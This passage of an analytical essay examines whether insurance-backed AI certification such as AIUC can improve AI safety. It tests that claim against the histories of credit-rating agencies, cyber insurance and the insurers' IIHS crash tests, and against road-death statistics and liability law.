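Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies. Companies that issued bonds paid the agencies to rate them, which helped inflate ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Labenz, who once worked in financial services, added that an issuer who disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Kvist replied that Moody's had no "financial skin in the game outside of trust", meaning it did not lose money directly when its ratings proved wrong. Insurance, he said, would give AIUC a reason to keep its standards high.

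The strength of that reason depends on how AIUC earns its money. Dattani said AIUC would work as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies while insurers carry the losses. The insurers would pay AIUC according to the profit on those policies, so large claims would reduce or wipe out its pay. But vendors also pay AIUC every year for certification. Kvist said the fee runs roughly from five figures into six, and a later claim does not cancel it.

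Suppose 100 vendors each pay $50,000 for certification and another $50,000 for insurance, and AIUC receives a fifth of the underwriting profit. If claims come to $3 million, the $5 million in premiums leaves a profit of $2 million, ignoring other costs. AIUC gets $400,000 of that, plus $5 million in certification fees. Now suppose AIUC relaxes its tests and attracts 20 more vendors. Premiums rise to $6 million, but claims double to $6 million and the profit disappears. AIUC loses its $400,000 share but gains $1 million in fees, leaving it $600,000 better off, while the insurers lose their $1.6 million share.

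If each vendor instead paid $500,000 for insurance and claims grew in proportion, AIUC's share of the profit would start at $4 million, and AIUC would lose more than it gained by relaxing the tests. Kvist's argument therefore becomes stronger as the insurance business grows relative to certification. It would be stronger still if AIUC had to pay a fixed share of every claim.

It also applies only to vendors who buy insurance. Stan (2026), in *Lovable's answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd's*, writes that "certification and liability arrive together", but Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes the insurance as a separate product that companies may buy after certification. Dattani expects almost every valuable use of AI to need outside testing, but not necessarily insurance. If a certified vendor doesn't buy insurance, AIUC has little more at stake than Moody's did.

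Kvist's better reply is that insurers will drop AIUC if losses are large, which would put it out of business. Insurers see the claims, know their losses and can leave when a contract ends, so they probably monitor AIUC better than most bond investors monitored rating agencies. But this is still a threat to AIUC's reputation, and that kind of threat failed to discipline Moody's. Insurers may also act only after AIUC has issued lax certificates for several years.

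UL also complicates Kvist's diagnosis. For most of its history it was funded by fees from the companies whose products it tested, and it paid nothing when a toaster started a fire. By his reasoning, it should have failed as Moody's did. It probably did better because a faulty appliance fails sooner and more visibly than a bad mortgage bond, and because for decades manufacturers had few other laboratories to choose from. Today many laboratories compete, and OSHA checks them. AIUC has no comparable outside body to accredit it, and creating one would address more of Zeltser's objection than a profit share does.

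### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the nearest precedent in software, but Kvist and Dattani use it mainly to predict how AI cover will develop. They say on The Cognitive Revolution that in the early 2000s it was unclear whether existing policies covered data leaks and computer failures. Insurers and customers spent years suing each other, and insurers eventually sold cyber cover separately. Kvist and Dattani expect the same to happen with AI. They do not claim that cyber insurance made computers safer, and the evidence that it did is weak.

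Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity scholar, argues in *Cyberinsurance Policy* (2022) that insurers have struggled to collect the data they need to tell which precautions prevent losses. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), she, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and Daniel Woods found part of the reason by interviewing people who respond to breaches. After an attack, the victim usually calls a lawyer, often one its insurer has chosen, and the lawyer hires the technical investigators, which helps keep their findings out of court. For the same reason, lawyers often tell investigators not to write a full report or recommend improvements, so the insurer may pay for an investigation and learn little from it.

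In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff apply these lessons to AI and doubt that insurers will do much better there. Their warning is more persuasive than the comparison with toasters, because cyber insurers, like AI insurers, deal with changing software and adaptive attackers. Still, after ransomware claims surged around 2020, many cyber insurers eventually refused to cover companies that did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Insurers could enforce a basic precaution once they knew which one they wanted, but reaching that point took about two decades and heavy losses.

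AIUC's tests could shorten that delay by finding some weaknesses before anyone makes a claim, but they cannot replace investigations of real failures. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC proposes a common way to classify incidents and near misses, and wants companies to keep records of what an agent did, which tools it used and who approved its actions. It also says that sharing this information would need safeguards for legal privilege, the same protection that kept information from cyber insurers. An AI insurer could avoid much of this problem by making access to those records a condition of cover, agreed before any lawsuit arises.

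## Insurers, crash tests and the fall in road deaths

Kvist's claim that insurers were ahead of the government on car safety rests on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers founded in 1959. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, he and his co-founders credit its ratings and insurers' premium discounts with spreading seatbelts and airbags before the law required them, and they say deaths per mile fell by about 80%. But the institute didn't issue its first crash ratings until 1995. By then federal rules had required seatbelts in new cars for 27 years, and Congress had already voted to require airbags.

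### Who acted first

| Year | Government | Insurers |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | | Found the IIHS |
| 1966 | Congress passes the first federal car safety law | |
| 1968 | First federal standards, including seatbelts | |
| 1969 | Federal agency first proposes airbags | IIHS begins its own research |
| 1979 | First federal crash ratings | |
| 1983 | | State Farm wins its airbag case in the Supreme Court |
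| 1991 | Congress makes airbags compulsory, with a phase-in | |
| 1995 | | First IIHS crash ratings |

Three insurance associations representing 80% of the American car insurance market set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). According to IIHS's *Who we are*, they meant it to support other organizations' highway safety work. Most safety campaigns of the time tried to make people drive better. Jameson Wetmore, a scholar of technology and society, describes in *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities* (2004) how reformers shifted some of the responsibility to carmakers, arguing that crashes would always happen and that cars should protect the people inside.

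In the 1950s Liberty Mutual paid for an experimental safety car with restraints and padded surfaces, which it built with the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. This is a better example than the IIHS of an insurer getting ahead of government, but carmakers were free to ignore the car.

Carmakers first offered factory-fitted lap belts as an option in 1956. Wisconsin required belts in the front seats of new cars from the 1962 model year, and other states followed. State law therefore helped belts spread even before 1966.

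William Haddon, a doctor, was the first head of the federal agency that is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In 1969 he left government and took over IIHS, the insurers' main research body, which began its own work under him. IIHS recalled on its 50th anniversary that insurers wanted data on crashes and repair costs. The institute says its crash tests then led to federal rules on fuel leaks and the first federal bumper standard. Much of its early influence therefore came through regulation.

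Premium discounts did little to increase airbag sales. Some insurers offered discounts in the 1970s, but General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, then withdrew the option. Dattani's claim that insurers developed the crash testing that led to airbags is partly right. The IIHS showed a congressional committee crash tests in which airbags worked, but carmakers and their suppliers developed the airbag.

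### Deaths per mile, before and after 1966

The official death rates are in FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026), a table from the Federal Highway Administration.

| Period | Deaths per 100 million miles | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1923–1959 | 21.02 to 5.17 | −75% |
| 1959–1966 | 5.17 to 5.50 | +6% |
| 1966–1995 | 5.50 to 1.73 | −69% |
| 1995–2024 | 1.73 to 1.19 | −31% |

Trout and colleagues' figure of a 90% fall in the death rate over the twentieth century is sound. The rate fell by 93% between 1923 and 2000, and the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, which uses a slightly different series, also gives 93% for 1923 to 2023. But by 1959, when insurers founded the IIHS, the rate had already fallen to a quarter of its 1923 level. By 2000 it had fallen to somewhat less than a third of its 1959 level. The IIHS cannot have contributed to the fall before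 1959, though insurers may deserve some credit for it because they had supported road-safety campaigns since the 1920s.

The 80% fall in Kvist's essay is also about right. The death rate fell 79% from 1959 to 2014, the year with the lowest rate on record. None of that fall came in the seven years when insurers had an institute, the IIHS, and the country had no federal car safety law. Annual deaths rose from 36,223 to 50,894 in those years, so the statistics don't support the claim that insurers cut deaths before government acted. The IIHS may still have prevented some deaths, because the baby boomers were starting to drive and young drivers crash more.

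### What the federal estimate can attribute

*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a report for NHTSA, estimated how many more people would have died if cars had kept their 1950s level of safety and nobody had worn a seat belt. Kahane's method starts with recorded deaths and removes one technology at a time. Suppose 381 belted drivers died in frontal collisions in cars with airbags and energy-absorbing steering columns. Airbags cut a belted driver's risk of death in such crashes by about a quarter, so 510 would have died without them. Removing belts as well raises the number to 879, and returning to the rigid steering columns of 1960 raises it to 1,000. In this example, the three technologies together saved 619 people.

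Across all crashes from 1960 to 2012, Kahane's total is 613,501 lives saved. Seatbelts account for more than half and frontal airbags for 7%. Only 1,320 of those lives, or about 0.2%, were saved from 1960 to 1966. Even if insurers deserved credit for every safer vehicle sold before the federal law, they could not have saved many people that way.

Safer vehicles also explain only part of the fall. The death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks dropped by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Kahane calculates that vehicle technology, including greater use of seat belts, would alone have cut the risk to 44% of its 1960 level, and that other changes would alone have cut it to 43%. Multiplying the two gives 19%, the share of the risk that remained after the 81% drop. The other changes include better roads, laws against drunk driving, faster emergency care and a smaller share of young drivers.

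Kahane estimates how many lives safety technologies saved, but his figures often cannot show which organization was responsible. He attributes about 42,000 lives saved to stronger door locks, which carmakers began improving well before the federal law. The first federal standard for them largely copied the industry's own. Kahane worked for the agency whose rules he was assessing, so his estimate should be treated with some caution. He also concedes that without safer cars the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, which would have saved some of the same people.

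The biggest jump in his figures came between 1984 and 1988, when the number of lives saved each year rose from 4,835 to 11,292. States had begun requiring people to wear the seat belts already in their cars.

### State Farm's fight for a federal rule

Insurers helped bring about those belt laws. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seatbelts, starting with 1982 models. The Reagan administration cancelled the order in 1981, and State Farm and an association of other insurers sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court found the cancellation arbitrary, partly because the agency had never considered dropping the seatbelt option and requiring airbags.

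The department issued a new rule in 1984 but offered to drop it if states with two-thirds of the population passed seat belt laws. Carmakers that wanted to avoid airbags then lobbied the states for belt laws. Too few states passed laws that met the department's conditions, so the rule stayed, and many drivers ended up with both a belt law and an airbag. State Farm's lawsuit, which sought to restore a regulation, may have saved more lives than any premium discount.

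The same story supports Kvist's complaint that regulation is slow, since 22 years passed between the first airbag proposal and the act of Congress. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst write in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that NHTSA met legal and political resistance and retreated from requiring new technology to recalling defective cars. The historian Lee Vinsel is more favorable to regulators, arguing in *Moving Violations* (2019) that rules repeatedly pushed carmakers to develop technology they had neglected. The two accounts are compatible, because a slow regulator can still achieve more than a market in which few buyers ask for safety.

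### What the IIHS tests achieved

The best evidence for insurers' role in car safety comes from after 1995. About half the vehicles in the first IIHS crash test earned one of the two lowest ratings, and nearly all have earned the top rating since the 2013 model year. In 2012 the IIHS introduced the small overlap test, in which only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier, as when a driver clips a tree. Most vehicles did badly at first, and carmakers redesigned them. The IIHS didn't need rulemaking to introduce the test, and it could toughen its tests whenever cars caught up.

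Some carmakers improved only what the IIHS tested. In 2016 the IIHS crashed the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one did well enough for a good rating. The IIHS began rating the passenger side the following year. AIUC's repeat tests could likewise miss weaknesses if they reuse attacks that vendors have already blocked.

Side airbags would have been a better example for Kvist than frontal ones. No federal standard explicitly requires them, yet 97% of new cars and light trucks had some form of them by the 2011 model year. Kahane lists the institute's side test among the incentives for installing them, along with federal standards and ratings.

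IIHS (2026) estimates that vehicle improvements made in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. Just over a million people died on American roads in that period, so by the institute's estimate its tests reduced deaths by a little under 5%. That is a large achievement for $600 million of insurers' money, but far less than the 80% in Kvist's essay. The estimate may also be too high, because the researchers assumed that the share of vehicles with good ratings would not have risen without the tests. Federal rules and competition would probably have improved some vehicles anyway.

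### The dispute over insurers as regulators

Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers can do this kind of work. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), argue that insurers can sometimes regulate better than government because they have detailed data on losses and can charge careless customers more. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are much more doubtful in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They argue that an insurer can often make money by charging for a risk without reducing it, and that its competitors benefit for free from any safety research it pays for.

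Insurers can get around the second problem by sharing costs, as they did through the IIHS. Suppose each death its tests prevented would have cost car insurers only $50,000, since many policies pay little for a death. The 48,352 deaths would have cost them $2.4 billion, four times what they spent on the institute. But an insurer with a tenth of the market would have saved only about $240 million, so it would have lost money by paying for the tests by itself. AI insurers have no comparable institute yet, though the proposed mutual for AI developers could fill that role.

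Trout accepts that moral hazard is the default, but argues that insurance can still reduce harm where customers were already taking too little care. He thinks this is true of the leading AI developers, which are racing one another and could go bankrupt before paying for a catastrophe. This is a good reason to want someone else's money at stake, but it leaves open whether insurers would know which safeguards to demand.

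### Liability and compulsory cover

Car insurers could count on a steady flow of claims. Courts had long experience deciding who pays when one driver hits another, and most drivers eventually had to carry insurance. According to CSIS, Massachusetts made it compulsory in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire followed. But only three states required it when insurers founded the IIHS.

AI has neither advantage yet. The law does not generally require AI developers to insure against the harm their models cause, although the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for such a requirement. OpenAI's standard business terms cap most of its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and other developers offer similar terms, so much of the risk passes to the companies that use the models. CSIS reports that the cumulative number of American lawsuits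 over generative AI grew more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025, so courts will settle some questions about liability. But the sums range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which makes the size of a typical claim hard to estimate.

Car insurers covered drivers, but design changes had to come from carmakers, so the IIHS relied on public ratings and lobbying. Similarly, an insurer that covers a bank's chatbot can make the bank add safeguards but has little power over the company that trained the model. If insurers jointly paid for public safety ratings of the models themselves, they would be following the IIHS more closely than AIUC does by certifying one product at a time.

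Trout wants legislators to deal with liability first. For certain catastrophes he favors no-fault liability, under which victims would not have to prove that a developer was negligent. He cites workers' compensation as an example. After the law made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery and other changes in factories may explain part of that fall, but the fact that insurers acted after the law changed fits Trout's case for starting with liability. If AI companies fail to form a mutual and the market still falls short, Trout would consider making them buy catastrophe cover and more or less forcing insurers to offer it. He says these views are not necessarily AIUC's.

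AIUC's own requests are milder. Trout and colleagues say that policymakers can help by assigning liability more clearly. In July 2026 AIUC published a report with co-authors from insurers and AI companies that called for a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also recommended requiring insurers to declare whether each policy covers AI. The report found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in conventional policies that do not mention it, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Some in the industry call the warnings overblown and see them as part of a push to sell new AI insurance. AIUC would gain if companies discovered that they needed separate cover, but the discovery would also help companies that wrongly believe they are already covered.

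CSIS also wants an incident database, and it wants governments to license private organizations to check AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this licensing idea, paid for the CSIS research. Connecticut has approved a voluntary pilot that begins in July 2027. A bill in Ohio would go further by presuming that the owner of a verified system is not liable for harms the check covered, unless there is clear evidence of misconduct or concealment. This could undermine Kvist's scheme. If victims of a verified system seldom win in court, its insurer will pay few claims and have little reason to care whether the check was any good.

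The federal government is now leading the push for outside audits of the largest AI developers. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. AIUC was already certifying AI agents by then, so Kvist can fairly say that private audits of products came first. But the White House commitments apply to the companies that build the most powerful models, and insurers have made the least progress with those companies.

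The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Insurers could strengthen the audits by asking to see the results and refusing to insure a company that ignored serious findings. They would then be adding pressure to a program that government had started, much as the IIHS did after 1969.
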